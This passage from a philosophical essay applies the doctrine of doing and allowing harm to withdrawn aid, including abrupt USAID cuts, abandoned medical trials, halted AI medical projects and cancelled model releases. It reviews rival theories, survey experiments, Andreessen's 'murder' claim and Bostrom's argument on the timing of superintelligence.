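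Piper's comparison differs from the one American courts usually make. Someone who has taken HIV drugs for fifteen years would probably have died without them, so she is hardly worse off than if the programme had never existed. But while the supply seemed secure, she and her clinic had little reason to look for another. By stopping without warning, the government deprived her of the chance to find one that a year's notice would have given her. This kind of reliance fits the part of the Restatement's rule about people who give up other opportunities to get help, but not the requirement that they end up worse off than before the aid began.

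How much the suddenness of the cuts harmed people depends on whether they could have found another supplier. Harford thinks South Africa could afford its own HIV drugs, and its government did promise money to keep people on treatment. Nigeria quickly found an extra $200 million for health, while American health aid fell by perhaps $500 million. But in the Democratic Republic of Congo, according to The Bulwark's *Yes, the Cuts to USAID Have Killed*, the United States had paid for 89% of the response to AIDS. New Lines Magazine's *The Zero People Who Died After USAID Was Dismantled* describes people in camps in north-eastern Nigeria who had no other health service, and who rationed their HIV drugs and then gave up treatment.

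Someone in such a camp may have had almost no chance without American aid, so nearly everything she lost was a benefit she had only because of the aid. By the reliance test, the government therefore harmed her less than it harmed a South African who could have found another clinic, even though she lost more. We can use the test to decide which losses need the stronger justification, but we shouldn't use it to measure how bad the losses were.

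Some African critics of aid would say that the people in the camp did lose something of their own. The Bulwark's *What USAID’s Dismantling Looks Like on the Ground in Africa* describes their argument that aid lets governments avoid blame for failing to provide services. If they are right, the poorest patients gave up other protection too, because their governments never built the clinics and supply chains they would have needed without aid. Defenders of the cuts often cite dependence as a reason to end aid. It may well be one, but it is also a reason to end aid slowly, because the more a country depends on outside help, the more a sudden stop harms it.

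Similarly, the Libertarian Institute objects that the *Lancet* projection assumes charities and other governments could not replace the lost aid. Perhaps they could have replaced more of it, but they would have needed time. The kind of handover that critics of the cuts wanted would have helped Nigeria or South Africa more than the Congo.

The reply that nobody is owed another's money is therefore a fairly good answer to the claim that ending aid is always killing. It doesn't answer Piper, because the suddenness took away her patients' chance to get medicine from somebody else, and America had no right to take that chance away. The reply also doesn't address promises. Net American commitments to Afghanistan fell from $743 million to slightly below zero because the United States took back money it had already promised. A clinic that hired nurses because of such a promise could appeal to the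 promise as well as to its need.

### Trials that stopped midway

The order to stop work also applied to medical research, and some volunteers still had experimental devices in their bodies. The *New York Times* reported in February 2025 that the freeze had interrupted more than thirty studies. In one, women in South Africa were wearing experimental vaginal rings, part of an effort to develop a single device to prevent both HIV and pregnancy. Some researchers ignored the order so they could remove the rings.

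Unlike patients who lose a treatment, these women were healthy volunteers in an early trial. Such volunteers have little to gain from the device, and they accept its risks because the researchers promise to watch for problems and to remove it at the end. If the researchers walk away, any injury comes from the device they put there, so they do harm by abandoning the trial. The reply about other people's money is weakest here, because the volunteers were doing the researchers a favour.

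A rule in American law comes close to this case. *Filter v. McCabe* (Bucks County Court of Common Pleas, 1998) quotes a section of the Restatement on people who take charge of someone too helpless to protect himself. They must take reasonable care while he is in their charge, and they are liable if they stop and leave him worse off than they found him. A trial volunteer is not helpless in general, but she may be unable to remove or check a device without the people who fitted it.

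The case of Rita Leggett, an Australian with severe epilepsy, is harder. She joined a trial of a brain implant, made by the American company NeuroVista, that warned her when a seizure was likely so that she could take medicine in time. In 2013 the company ran out of money, and the doctors advised the participants to have their implants removed. Leggett and her husband offered to remortgage their house to buy hers, but they failed, and surgeons took it out. *MIT Technology Review* told her story in 2023.

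She had epilepsy before the implant, and the implant needed its manufacturer's support. She does not seem to have given up another treatment that would have protected her equally well. Judging by her seizures alone, she lost something that only the company had given her, so by stopping, the company allowed her to return to roughly her earlier state.

But Leggett had come to feel that the device was part of her, and she grieved for it long after the operation. She would not have suffered that loss if she had never had the implant, so perhaps some of it belongs with the 25 points. Ordinary disappointment does not seem to count as reliance, because anyone who loses a great benefit misses it, and if such grief always counted, nobody could withdraw a benefit without doing harm. That argument is less convincing where the provider set out to change how a person lives and thinks, and knew that the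 change might not be reversible. Users attached to a chatbot that its developer retires may have a weaker form of this complaint.

By the time NeuroVista failed, it could not have supported the implant for much longer. Earlier, it could still have chosen to set money aside or arrange for someone else to take over the devices.

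## Checking the verdict against rival accounts and survey evidence

The questions so far follow McMahan's test, corrected for reliance. On that test, some people who remove a barrier do harm and others only allow it. Several philosophers disagree and put all removals in one class, though they differ about which. A provider's defence is rather weak if it works only when McMahan is right, so a verdict is worth checking against these rival accounts too.

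Any such account has to explain two cases. In Samuel Rickless's case Hospital, a doctor unplugs a patient from a respirator to save five others. In the other case, an enemy pulls the firefighter's net from under a falling man. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says that the doctor seems clearly to allow harm and the enemy seems clearly to do it, and McMahan's test gives both results. A philosopher who puts every removal in the same class has to explain away one of these impressions.

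### Treating every removal as doing harm

Warren Quinn holds that someone does harm if his most direct contribution to it is an action. One contribution is more direct than another if the other matters only because it explains the first. Suppose a nurse takes a sleeping pill and so fails to give a patient his midnight medicine. Taking the pill matters only because it explains why she gave no medicine, so her most direct contribution is an inaction. The enemy pulls the net away and the doctor unplugs the respirator, so the most direct contribution of each is an action.

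For Quinn, an object's action can also count as the agent's. In his example, a man is taking a train to reach some drowning people he can save when he sees someone tied to the track ahead. He could stop the train but lets it run on. Quinn thinks the man kills that person, because the train is taking him where he wants to go. If he had some other reason for not stopping it, and would not have minded if someone else had stopped it, he would not have killed. By the same reasoning, a hospital that fitted its respirators with timers to save money, and let one run out, would presumably do harm even though nobody touched the machine.

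Quinn argues that the distinction matters morally because a person's body is his own. Frances Howard-Snyder objects that this shows only that some rights must take priority. One could just as well rank rights over the upper half of the body above rights over the lower half. The objection is especially hard for Quinn to answer in cases of removal. Even if people need a strong right against being shot, it does not follow that they need an equally strong right against someone else turning off his own machine.

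Hospital is the hardest case for Quinn. On his account, the doctor kills one patient to save five, so she would need the same kind of justification as the rescue worker who pushes the boulder onto Charlie. That is very hard to believe. Quinn might say that unplugging the machine matters only because it explains why the hospital stops helping, as the pill explains why the nurse gave no medicine. But he did not work out such an exception, and the same reasoning might excuse some removals he would want to condemn.

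Jonathan Bennett also counts active removals as doing harm, but for a different reason. He asks whether most of the ways the agent could have behaved at the time would have led to the harm. If I pour salt on a slug and it dies, I do the harm, because most of the other things I could have done would have left it alive. If I leave it in the path of a car, I allow the harm, because most of what I could have done would also have left it there. Hardly any of the enemy's possible movements would have removed the net, and hardly any of the doctor's would have unplugged the patient, so both count as doing harm.

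Hospital is not a problem for Bennett, because he thinks the distinction between killing and letting die has no moral weight in itself. In his view, killing seems worse because the harm is usually easy to avoid. When only a few of the things someone could do would cause a death, avoiding it is usually easy, whereas saving someone often takes a particular and perhaps burdensome act. When killing and letting die are equally easy to avoid, and everything else is equal, he sees no moral difference between them.

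The main objections are to where Bennett draws the line. In Quinn's example, if Henry keeps perfectly still, dust will settle on a tiny circuit and set off an explosion that kills Bill. Any movement would prevent it. Since almost everything Henry could do would save Bill, Bennett's measure counts staying still as doing harm, though Henry seems only to let Bill die. Bennett replies that such cases are so rare that people wrongly assume keeping still is always a way of allowing harm. He points out that it isn't if you find yourself sitting on someone's chest and he will suffocate unless you move.

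Howard-Snyder's objection bears more closely on withdrawn aid. An assassin, Sassan, shoots Victor while a second assassin, Baxter, stands ready to shoot if Sassan hesitates. Most of what Sassan could have done would have ended with Victor dead, so on Bennett's measure he seems not to have done the harm. By the same measure, if a second enemy had been waiting to pull the net away, the first would merely have allowed the fall. The measure also goes wrong in this way in the case of Franz the torturer, whose colleague would have done the same thing in his place.

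### Treating every removal as allowing harm

Rickless follows Foot in treating every removal of a barrier as allowing harm, and Hospital supports his view. The doctor acts and the patient dies as a result, yet few people would say she killed him. The enemy with the net is a harder case for Rickless. He thinks people are reacting to the enemy's malice, so he replaces the enemy with a well-meaning passer-by.

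Even without malice, however, some removals do not look like standing by. In Woollard's Drive-Away, Bob takes Victor's car because he needs to reach a hospital, and he wishes Victor no harm. This still seems much worse than if Bob had taken his own car.

Rickless could attribute this to the theft, but the philosophers Christian Barry and Gerhard Øverland have a case in which nobody owns the barrier. One runaway cart will cost a man an arm or a leg unless he shifts a rock. The rock is also blocking the path of another cart, and when he shifts it, that cart rolls on and kills an innocent person. People do not usually have to give up a limb to save a stranger, so if moving the rock merely allows the death, he seems free to do it. Barry and Øverland think it is plainly impermissible, but Woollard does not agree that this is plain. Perhaps the most one can say is that the equivalence Rickless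 needs is not obvious here, even without malice or theft.

### Making removal a third category

Matthew Hanser, Timothy Hall, and Barry and Øverland agree that removing a barrier is neither a standard case of doing harm nor a standard case of allowing it. They disagree about how bad it is, which matters more for judging a withdrawal than how it is classified.

Hanser calls the category "preventing people from being saved". He thinks it is a way of doing harm but, other things being equal, no worse than letting someone die. There is reason to think it worse when the agent does not own what the victim needs. This lets him excuse the doctor and condemn the enemy, so in practice he mostly agrees with McMahan. If he is right, Foot and Quinn cannot explain why killing is worse than letting die merely by saying that rights against interference are stronger, because pulling away a net also interferes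 with someone. The hardest case for Hanser is probably the man who takes back his own net to protect its expensive frame. Because the man owns the net, ownership gives no reason to think the act worse than letting die, yet many people would call it murder.

Hall calls such cases "denials of resources". He argues that nobody has shown what they have in common with failing to act, and that how wrong they are depends largely on who has a right to the resource. By contrast, when someone pushes a man off a cliff, it hardly matters who owns the cliff. He also thinks that the constraint on doing harm comes from rights that don't depend on any political arrangement, whereas the limits on denying resources do not come from such rights. His account fits a cancelled welfare payment rather well, since whether the recipient has a claim depends on the law. It fits the loose rock much less well, because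 nobody has a special right to the rock, yet a man who kicks it out of the path of a runaway car seems to do something worse than deny the driver a resource.

Barry and Øverland call the third category enabling harm. They compare three cases.

- Push: a cart stands at the top of a hill. Sue pushes it, and it rolls down and injures Bill.
- Stay Back: the cart is already rolling. Sue could stop it by putting a rock in its way but does not, and it injures Bill.
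- Remove: the cart is rolling towards a rock that would stop it. Sue takes the rock away, and the cart injures Bill.

Barry and Øverland first ask how Sue is relevant to Bill's injury. In Push and Remove she is relevant because of something she did, which they call a relevant action. In Stay Back she is relevant because she did not put the rock there. Next they ask whether a complete causal process runs from her action to the injury. In Push it does, because energy passes from Sue to the cart and from the cart to Bill. In Remove, if she kicks the rock aside, such a process may connect her to whatever the rock hits, but none runs from her through the cart to Bill. On their account, someone does harm when there is both a relevant action and a complete causal process, enables harm when there is only a relevant action, and allows harm when there is neither.

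A complete causal process can begin with a release of stored energy instead of a transfer of energy. In a further case, Dislodge, a rock holds the cart's wheel, and the cart starts to roll when Sue takes the rock away. Barry and Øverland count this as doing harm because she has released energy stored in the cart. This lets them count shooting someone as doing harm even when the gun's trigger fires the bullet by removing a barrier. Their account would also seem to count opening a trapdoor under a man, or taking down a net that is already holding a climber, as doing harm, whoever owns the trapdoor or the net. But a rescuer who is holding a climber on a rope and lets go because his strength is failing also releases stored energy, so the same reasoning would count him as doing harm. McMahan would much more plausibly say that he has stopped helping.

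Barry and Øverland place enabling harm between doing harm and allowing harm. They say that a person "gives rise to cost" when her location, movements or agency results in harm to someone. Sue usually gives rise to cost in Push and Remove but not in Stay Back, so she may have to bear greater costs to protect Bill in the first two cases. She has to bear the greatest costs in Push, because people who do harm have more control over whether they give rise to cost than people who enable harm.

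Woollard finds Barry and Øverland's two main ideas underdeveloped. How someone is relevant to a harm depends on which fact about her behaviour we pick out, and they give no rule for picking it. We can often sensibly say how someone failed to do something. When Woollard is late to collect her children, for example, her husband asks whether she was trying to start a broken-down car or playing with a puppy, and both answers mention actions. She also objects to the idea of complete causal processes, because a registrar can marry a couple, and a person can give money through a bank, without any transfer of energy that matters. Barry and Øverland say they do not mean to cover such cases, which limits their account's use for judging a cancelled donation.

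Woollard's main objection is that some removals, such as Bob's taking Victor's car, do harm. She thinks the others enable harm, which she counts as a way of allowing it, though one that is harder to justify than standing by. Woollard, Barry and Øverland therefore agree that pushing differs morally from enabling, and enabling from standing by. She suggests that their remaining disagreement is partly about the word "allow". The substantive part concerns ownership, because she thinks a claim on the barrier can turn its removal into doing harm.

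### How people classify removals

Philosophers on every side appeal to what most people would say. *Doing, Allowing, and Enabling Harm* (Barry, Lindauer and Øverland 2014) reports three experiments that tested this, each with 240 American users of MTurk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. The experiments used versions of Push, Stay Back and Remove in which John is the agent and Tom the victim. They added a fourth case, Interpose, in which a cart is rolling towards Tom and John puts down a rock that stops Tom from getting out of the way.

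Each case came in a culpable version, in which John knows that Tom will be hurt and could easily avoid it, and an innocent version, in which he does not know and could not be expected to. Each participant read one of the eight versions, so each version received thirty answers. The first group chose between "doing harm" and "allowing harm". The second group could also choose "enabling harm". The third group rated, from 1 to 7, how far they agreed that John should compensate Tom.

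| Case | Chose "allowing" out of two labels (culpable / innocent) | Chose "enabling" out of three labels (culpable / innocent) | Agreement that John should compensate Tom (culpable / innocent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push | 17% / 43% | 13% / 53% | 6.17 / 4.87 |
| Stay Back | 90% / 93% | 20% / 17% | 4.27 / 2.63 |
| Interpose | 40% / 60% | 53% / 77% | 6.00 / 2.60 |
| Remove | 37% / 80% | 37% / 63% | 5.87 / 2.50 |

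When people had only two labels to choose from, Remove fell between Push and Stay Back. Controlling for whether John was culpable, the odds of choosing "allowing" were about 3.7 times as high for Remove as for Push, and about a ninth as high as for Stay Back. This is some evidence against the view that ordinary judgement classifies every removal the same way.

The evidence that people have a definite third category is weaker. In the culpable version of Remove, participants split almost evenly, with eleven choosing "enabling", ten "doing" and nine "allowing". "Enabling" was also the most popular label for the innocent version of Push, which every philosopher in the debate counts as doing harm. Many participants may have chosen "enabling" because it sounded less accusing than "doing".

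The results also cast doubt on one of Barry and Øverland's later arguments for the category. They say judgements about clear cases hold steady whatever the agent knew, whereas judgements about removals vary with culpability. But the share who said John did harm in Push fell from 83% when he was culpable to 57% when he was innocent. The fall for Remove was larger, from 63% to 20%, though the difference between the two effects was not statistically significant. With thirty people for each version, the experiment could easily have missed a real difference.

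These figures give Rickless some support, since 80% of people said that an innocent John merely allowed the harm in Remove. But his explanation fits the answers about compensation less well. In the culpable versions of Remove and Stay Back, John knows the same things and could avoid the harm just as easily, but people thought he owed Tom more for taking the rock away than for failing to put one there (5.87 against 4.27). If culpability alone explained their answers, the two ratings should have been about the same. Rickless could reply that a man who takes away a rock, knowing what will happen, seems more malicious than one who stands by, and the experiment did not ask participants what they thought of John's motives.

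### How moral judgement affects the labels

In 2008 the psychologist Fiery Cushman and the philosophers Joshua Knobe and Walter Sinnott-Armstrong tested more directly whether people choose these labels partly because of what they already think of the act. According to *What counts as killing and what as letting die*, an account of later research, they described two doctors whose identical behaviour led to the death of a homeless patient. Half the participants read about a doctor who cared about the patient's dignity, and the other half about one who despised the patient and wanted to save time and hospital resources. Participants who condemned euthanasia were more likely to say that the doctor "ended" the patient's life. Cushman and his colleagues concluded that people are more inclined to describe bad behaviour as doing than as allowing.

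A later experiment found a similar effect with a different feature of the case. In *How do people use ‘killing’, ‘letting die’ and related bioethical concepts*, Rodríguez-Arias, Rodríguez López and colleagues (2020) questioned 184 medical students and professionals and 122 students from other fields. Everyone read about a doctor who withholds a ventilator, a doctor who withdraws one, and a doctor who gives a lethal injection. Half the participants were told that the patient wanted this, and half that the patient opposed it. They then said whether the doctor ended the patient's life or allowed it to end, whether the doctor or the illness caused the death, and whether the doctor killed the patient, let the patient die or enabled the death.

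People tended to treat the illness as the cause and the doctor as allowing the death when the patient wanted to die, but they treated the doctor as the cause when the patient did not want to die. Rodríguez-Arias and colleagues found this effect whether the doctor withheld treatment or gave an injection. They also found that participants often preferred "enabled" when it was available. This supports the 2014 result about the word's popularity but is not a direct replication, because the cases and participants were quite different.

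It also makes it harder to draw conclusions from people's use of the word "enabling." On Barry and Øverland's definition, taking a patient off a ventilator enables a death, but giving a lethal injection does not, because a complete causal process runs from the syringe to the death. If people say that a doctor who gives an injection at the patient's request "enables" death, they are not using the word in Barry and Øverland's sense.

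In an article on the results, Hannikainen, Monasterio-Astobiza and Rodríguez-Arias (2020) contrast two theories of what people mean by "killing" and "letting die". On a "commissive" reading, the difference is whether someone acts. On a "deontic" reading, which they trace to the bioethicists Bernard Gert, Charles Culver and Danner Clouser, a doctor kills if the death results from a breach of duty, and the patient's wishes help determine that duty. The effect of consent fits the deontic reading much better.

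Judgements about causation also influence moral judgements. Cushman and Young (2011) found that whether someone acted or failed to act affects moral judgement mainly by changing how far people see them as the cause. So people may call a withdrawal "killing" because it looks wrong, and then think it worse because they see it as killing.

An experiment by Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky raises similar doubts. Participants were told that a disease was expected to kill 600 people. When the options were to save 200 for certain or take a one-in-three chance of saving all 600, 72% chose to save the 200. When the same certain outcome was described as 400 people dying, only 22% chose it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports the worry that the doctrine of doing and allowing rests on the same habit of treating a loss as worse than a missed gain. This worry applies particularly to withdrawn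 aid, because one can describe the same patient as losing her treatment or as no longer receiving a gift.

Frances Kamm replies that the doctrine still makes a difference when everyone stands to lose. Suppose a driver is taking five healthy people to get antivenom before a plague of snakes arrives, and can get there in time only by running over a healthy person in the road. Kamm holds that he may not do it, though all six face a loss. She adds that the right baseline is normally what would happen if the agent did not intervene. But this baseline does not settle cases of withdrawn aid. If a machine needs its owner's electricity every day, it is unclear whether leaving it on counts as not intervening or as continuing to intervene. McMahan's second question is one attempt to decide that, so the baseline cannot serve as an independent check on that question.

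### What the surveys can and cannot settle

A survey can refute a philosopher's claim that nearly everyone would classify a case in a certain way. These surveys show that people disagree about Remove, and that many change their description when the agent's knowledge or the patient's wishes change. Rickless was therefore right to suspect that moral disapproval affects how people describe a case.

Surveys cannot show which judgement is distorted. People were more willing to say that John did harm when he was culpable, but either his culpability or his innocence could have misled them. His innocence may have misled them in Push, where 43% said that an innocent John merely allowed the injury, although philosophers generally agree that he did harm. If people use "ended the patient's life" to mean something like "wrongly brought about the death", their answers reflect what they think the doctor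 was entitled to do. Those answers then cannot help to justify what he did, for the reason Persson and Savulescu gave against McMahan's ownership clause.

Better-matched cases may not help much either. Räsänen and Häyry (2024) argue in *Fifty Years of Killing and Letting Die* that Rachels was wrong to take people's reaction to a case where letting die is clearly impermissible and apply it to cases where it is permissible. They think even a perfect analogy would fail, because people would divide over it as they already do over euthanasia.

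Neither study tests McMahan's claim that it matters whether the person who removes the aid also provided it, and more participants would not have changed that. John did not provide the rock he took away, and the experiment on doctors varied what they did and what the patient wanted, but not who had supplied the ventilator. An experiment based on the firefighter, the enemy and Rickless's passer-by would be a much better test, particularly if it kept their motives the same.

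Someone judging a real withdrawal can take these findings as a warning and test their verdict by describing the case again with a provider they like better, or one they like worse. If the verdict changes, it probably reflects their opinion of the provider, and they should ask again whose aid it was and what it needed.

### One withdrawal under each account

Suppose a man owns a machine that supplies a stranger with oxygen, and he pays all its running costs. He has promised her nothing, and she has not given up any other protection because of the machine. He switches it off to save money, and she dies of her lung disease.

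The accounts classify this act in four or five different ways, but they differ less on how much justification it needs. Quinn's is the only one on which the man plainly needs the kind of reason that would justify killing her, unless one of Quinn's unstated exceptions applies. Bennett counts the act as doing harm, but he doesn't think that in itself makes it worse than refusing to help. Most of the other accounts require less justification than they would for killing, though saving money may well not be enough even then.

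| Account | Verdict on the man | Reason, and what follows |
|---|---|---|
| McMahan | Allows harm | He provided the aid, and it needed more from him |
| Foot and Rickless | Allows harm | He removed an obstacle to a disease he did not cause |
| Woollard | Allows harm | The machine was his and she had no claim to it except need, but acting is harder to justify than standing by |
| Quinn | Does harm | His most direct contribution was an action, so he needs the stronger justification |
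| Bennett | Does harm | Most of what he could have done would have left the machine on, but this has no moral weight in itself |
| Hanser | Prevents her from being saved | This is a way of doing harm, but no worse than letting her die, because the machine was his |
| Hall | Denies her a resource | How wrong it is depends largely on who had a right to the machine, and he did |
| Barry and Øverland | Enables harm | He acted, but no complete causal process links him to her death, so he needs more justification than for standing by and less than for doing harm |

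## Judging a halt to an AI project or a cancelled release

In the earlier example, a laboratory is training a model to find tuberculosis in chest scans. Patients in rural clinics now wait about three weeks for a radiologist in the city to read their X-rays, and the model would give a result within minutes. The laboratory pays most of the cost, a charitable foundation pays the rest, and a group of hospitals has supplied old scans for the training. The managers come to doubt that the model is safe and halt the project. Some patients whom a quick result would have saved will die. Whether the laboratory has harmed them or only allowed them to come to harm depends a good deal on how far the project had progressed.

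### Is unfinished research aid?

If the halt comes during training, it isn't clear that the laboratory was helping anyone yet. *McMahan on the Withdrawal of Life-Prolonging Aid* quotes McMahan's 1993 rule, which is about someone who "requires or is dependent for survival on further aid". Nobody depends on a half-trained model in that way. The people it might help have never heard of it, and some have not yet caught the disease.

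It doesn't matter much that nobody can name these people. A firefighter who puts up a net before anyone has jumped is helping whoever jumps, and someone who repairs a dike protects families who will only move in next year. The more important difference is how much still has to happen before anyone benefits. The laboratory has to finish training the model, test it on patients unlike those in the old scans, satisfy a regulator and persuade clinics to use it. Several of these steps depend on other people, and the project could fail at any step.

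Under McMahan's test, a lifeguard who turns back halfway to a drowning man allows him to drown, because the rescue still needed more from the lifeguard. A laboratory in the middle of its research is further from any patient than the lifeguard is from the drowning man. It is more like someone building a lifeboat for a beach where people often drown. If he stops, he takes nothing away from the swimmers, though he has decided not to provide a boat.

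One could therefore say that the laboratory stops its own aid in progress, or that it never got as far as giving aid, but either way it allows the harm. Rival accounts mostly agree. Quinn would probably say that pressing the stop button matters only because it explains why the laboratory never supplies a model, just as the nurse's sleeping pill matters only because it explains the missed medicine. Persson and Savulescu would agree, because no clinic would have received a model even if the managers had made no decision.

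The description matters more when an outsider ends the project. Someone who holds the lifeguard back harms the drowning man, but it is much less clear that someone who steals the boatbuilder's timber harms a swimmer who drowns the following summer, though he does wrong the boatbuilder. Perhaps we can say only that the thief's responsibility grows with the chance that the boat would have been ready and in use.

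Even a lifeguard who turns back of his own accord can do harm if other strong swimmers stayed on the beach because they saw him go. Similarly, when a well-known laboratory takes up a problem, funders may turn down other groups and a smaller team may move to another disease. If the laboratory then quietly gives up, patients may be worse off than if it had never begun. This reliance is easy to miss because it was funders and other researchers, not the patients, who relied on the laboratory. The laboratory can usually prevent most of the damage with little effort by announcing promptly that it has stopped and passing on what it has learned, much as the Arizona ski patrol telephoned the county's rescuers.

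### The same project at four stages

Suppose the managers halt the project after training has finished but before they have told anyone outside about a release. The expensive part is over, and the laboratory could send the model to every clinic in the country in an afternoon. Because release would take so little effort, the halt is harder to justify if the doubts about safety are slight, but it still isn't a case of doing harm. Similarly, a man who keeps a finished lifeboat locked in his shed behaves much worse than one who ran out of timber to build it, but both fail to save the swimmer rather than harm him.

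A laboratory that holds the model back can still release it later, but if it deletes the only copy, it also decides for the foundation and the hospitals, which may have had a right to a copy under their agreements. If they did, the laboratory has destroyed something that was partly theirs, and it can't describe the deletion simply as stopping its own help.

Now suppose the laboratory has announced that it will release the model in March. The model still isn't reading anyone's scans, but the announcement may change what other people do. The health ministry, for example, may let its contract with the city radiologist lapse. If the laboratory cancels in February, it allows patients to lose the quicker results that only it would have given them. But if the contract has lapsed, some patients also get no reading at all, when they would have had a slow one if the laboratory had said nothing. To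 that extent the laboratory does harm, although the ministry shares the responsibility if it let the contract lapse too early.

The harm a cancelled release does depends on what the laboratory said beforehand. A ministry has a strong reason to drop its radiologist if the laboratory gave it a firm date and privately assured it that dropping the radiologist was safe, but little reason if the laboratory said only "We hope to release in March if the tests go well." The laboratory can repair this part of the damage by paying the radiologist until the ministry has a new contract, without releasing a model that it thinks is dangerous.

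The accounts of withdrawn aid differ on whether a laboratory that cancels an automatic release causes harm or allows it. Suppose a laboratory uploads an open-weight model, one whose parameters anyone can download, and schedules the files to become public at a set hour, but takes them down just before then. McMahan would presumably treat the laboratory like the donor who intercepts his own cheque, and say that it allows the harm because the aid was not yet operative. Persson and Savulescu would say that the laboratory causes the loss, since the clinics would have had the model if it had made no further decision. Anyone unconvinced by McMahan's treatment of the cheque should be equally doubtful here.

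In the last version, six clinics are using the model in a trial, and patients are starting treatment weeks sooner. The aid is operative, so much depends on whether it needs anything more from the laboratory. If the laboratory hosts the model, its position is much like that of the hospital with the ventilator, and it allows harm by switching the model off. If the clinics run copies on their own machines, the copies would go on working, and the laboratory does harm by disabling them. In both cases it also does harm to patients whose clinics have stopped sending X-rays to the city, unless it gives the clinics time to start again. The laboratory has duties to the trial's volunteers too, as in the interrupted medical trials of 2025.

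| Stage at which the laboratory halts | Does the aid need more from the laboratory? | Is it operative? | Who may have relied on it? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research under way | Yes, a great deal | No | Other research groups and their funders | Allows harm |
| Trained but unreleased | Yes, though very little | No | Other research groups and their funders | Allows harm, but needs a better reason if release would be easy and safe |
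| Release announced | Yes, unless the release is automatic | No | The ministry, which ended its contract | Allows the loss of quicker results, does harm where the old service has gone |
| Trial under way, hosted model | Yes | Yes | Clinics and trial patients | Allows harm, except where people gave up other protection |
| Trial under way, copies on clinics' machines | No | Yes | Clinics and trial patients | Does harm |

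Once a trial has begun, a decision to halt affects several groups of people differently. For people who would have had the model after a national release, the halt is still rather like abandoned research, but for patients in the six clinics it is a withdrawal. The laboratory could therefore cancel the national release but continue the trial for patients already enrolled, with a radiologist checking every result. If the doubt is about missed diagnoses, this might resolve it entirely.

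### When somebody else stops the project

A foundation that declines to renew its grant stops its own help to the laboratory, which can look for money elsewhere or carry on more slowly. The foundation therefore allows whatever harm follows. Its conduct would be harder to defend if it had required the laboratory to turn down another funder to get the grant and then cancelled without notice, because the laboratory would have given up other support for the grant. Reclaiming money that the laboratory has already properly spent also goes beyond ceasing to give.

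A real example is from October 2014, when the United States government paused new funding for gain-of-function research on influenza, SARS and MERS after a series of accidents with dangerous germs in federal laboratories. This research involves experiments that might make those viruses deadlier or help them spread more easily between mammals. The government asked researchers who already had funding to stop voluntarily. The pause affected about twenty projects, and the National Institutes of Health later exempted roughly half of them under a provision for work urgently needed to protect public health or national security. The government lifted the pause in December 2017 and introduced a new review process.

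On McMahan's test, the government was ending its own support, so if the pause delayed a vaccine, the government allowed the resulting harm. The exemptions made the decision easier to defend because they let the government continue work that people might soon need and stop work whose benefits were more remote. However, a funder that pays for most of a field has much more control over it than one foundation among many. For a virologist with no other source of funding, losing a federal grant may in practice be close to being forbidden to do the work.

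The hospitals that supplied the scans are harder to classify. If they refuse to send new scans to keep the model up to date, they merely stop helping. But they might instead demand that the laboratory delete a model it has already trained on the old ones. That model needs nothing more from the hospitals. If it hasn't been released yet, McMahan could say that the hospitals are withdrawing aid that isn't yet operative. Once clinics are running the model on their own machines, the demand looks much more like the man's act of unsealing the pipe. The hospitals might still be entitled to make it, for example if they had handed over the scans without their patients' permission. McMahan could then compare them to the owner of the stolen kidney.

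A regulator who forbids the release provided none of the aid and does not act for the laboratory, so on McMahan's test he seems to do harm to the patients. The same would be true of every official who has refused to license a medicine that turned out to work, which many readers will find hard to accept. A defender might say that the official stops the laboratory from exposing patients to a risk, and that the loss of the benefit is only a side effect. That seems a good justification for doing harm, but it doesn't show that the official merely allowed it.

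### "A form of murder"

In October 2023 the American venture capitalist Marc Andreessen published *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*. According to Fortune (2023), he wrote that any deceleration of AI will cost lives, and that deaths are "a form of murder" if they could have been prevented by an AI that was "prevented from existing". A second Fortune article (2023), published the next day, asked whether anyone was seriously calling for slower AI in science and medicine, and what Andreessen would say about the lives AI might end. Pixel Envy's *Marc Andreessen’s ‘Techno-Optimist Manifesto’* complains that he does not use the word "murder" for deaths that result from a lack of oversight.

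The question about medicine is now a weaker reply, because a company that halts a general-purpose model also delays whatever doctors and scientists would have done with it. The complaint about oversight is a stronger one. If a death counts as murder because a different decision about AI would have prevented it, then a careless release can be murder too, and we can't condemn a halt without asking what the release would have done.

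Andreessen's wording also fits some halts better than others. A government that bans a model prevents others from building it, whereas a laboratory that abandons its own model does not. So his claim is most plausible about governments, which may well need the stronger justification for blocking aid that others were about to give. Even then, murder is an intentional killing without adequate excuse, and a regulator who fears that a model is unsafe doesn't want the patients to die. Andreessen would have more of a point about a manager who knew that a finished model was safe and withheld it out of spite. Like Jones, who watched his cousin drown in the bath, that manager would have allowed the deaths, but he might be no better than a murderer.

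The best philosophical support for Andreessen probably comes from James Rachels, who devised the Jones example. In *Killing and Starving to Death*, Rachels applies the same view, that letting people die is as bad as killing them, to people who don't give to famine relief, and he admits that it may at first seem wildly implausible. If he is right, a laboratory that halts its tuberculosis project can't defend itself by saying that it only allowed the deaths. The same is true of a laboratory that never thought of working on tuberculosis and of an investor who put his money into a photo-sharing app. Rachels's view therefore gives no reason to single out people who stop, and it would make the word "murder" apply to almost everyone with money to spare.

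McMahan himself has doubts about how much weight his distinction can bear. On the last page of his 1993 article (quoted on the page *doing and allowing*), he imagines having to choose between killing one person to save two and letting the two die. He finds it hard to believe that how someone acts on that one occasion could matter more than all the extra life lost. Someone who uses his test to defend a halt should therefore be cautious about relying on it alone, particularly if a great many people would have benefited.

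### Bostrom on the cost of delay

The philosopher Nick Bostrom makes a much more careful argument about lives lost to delay in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). He points out that 170,000 people die every day, and argues that never building superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people, is therefore not a safe choice. He assumes that superintelligence could cure disease and ageing. He considers only the interests of people alive today, and compares them to a patient with severe heart disease who is deciding whether to have a risky operation. In his simplest model, building superintelligence at once would raise their life expectancy even if the chance that it would kill everyone were as high as 97%, though his later models give more weight to waiting.

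Bostrom is comparing outcomes. He does not claim that those who delay commit murder, and his argument doesn't depend on whether they do harm or allow it. Someone who accepts the doctrine of doing and allowing harm can agree with his figures and still object to the surgical analogy, because the heart patient decides for himself, while a company that launched a system which might kill everyone would be deciding for billions of people who had not agreed. A surgeon who operates without consent does harm if the patient dies, even if the odds were good. Bostrom says that the old and the sick have reason to prefer an earlier launch than the young and healthy do, which seems to make consent harder to assume.

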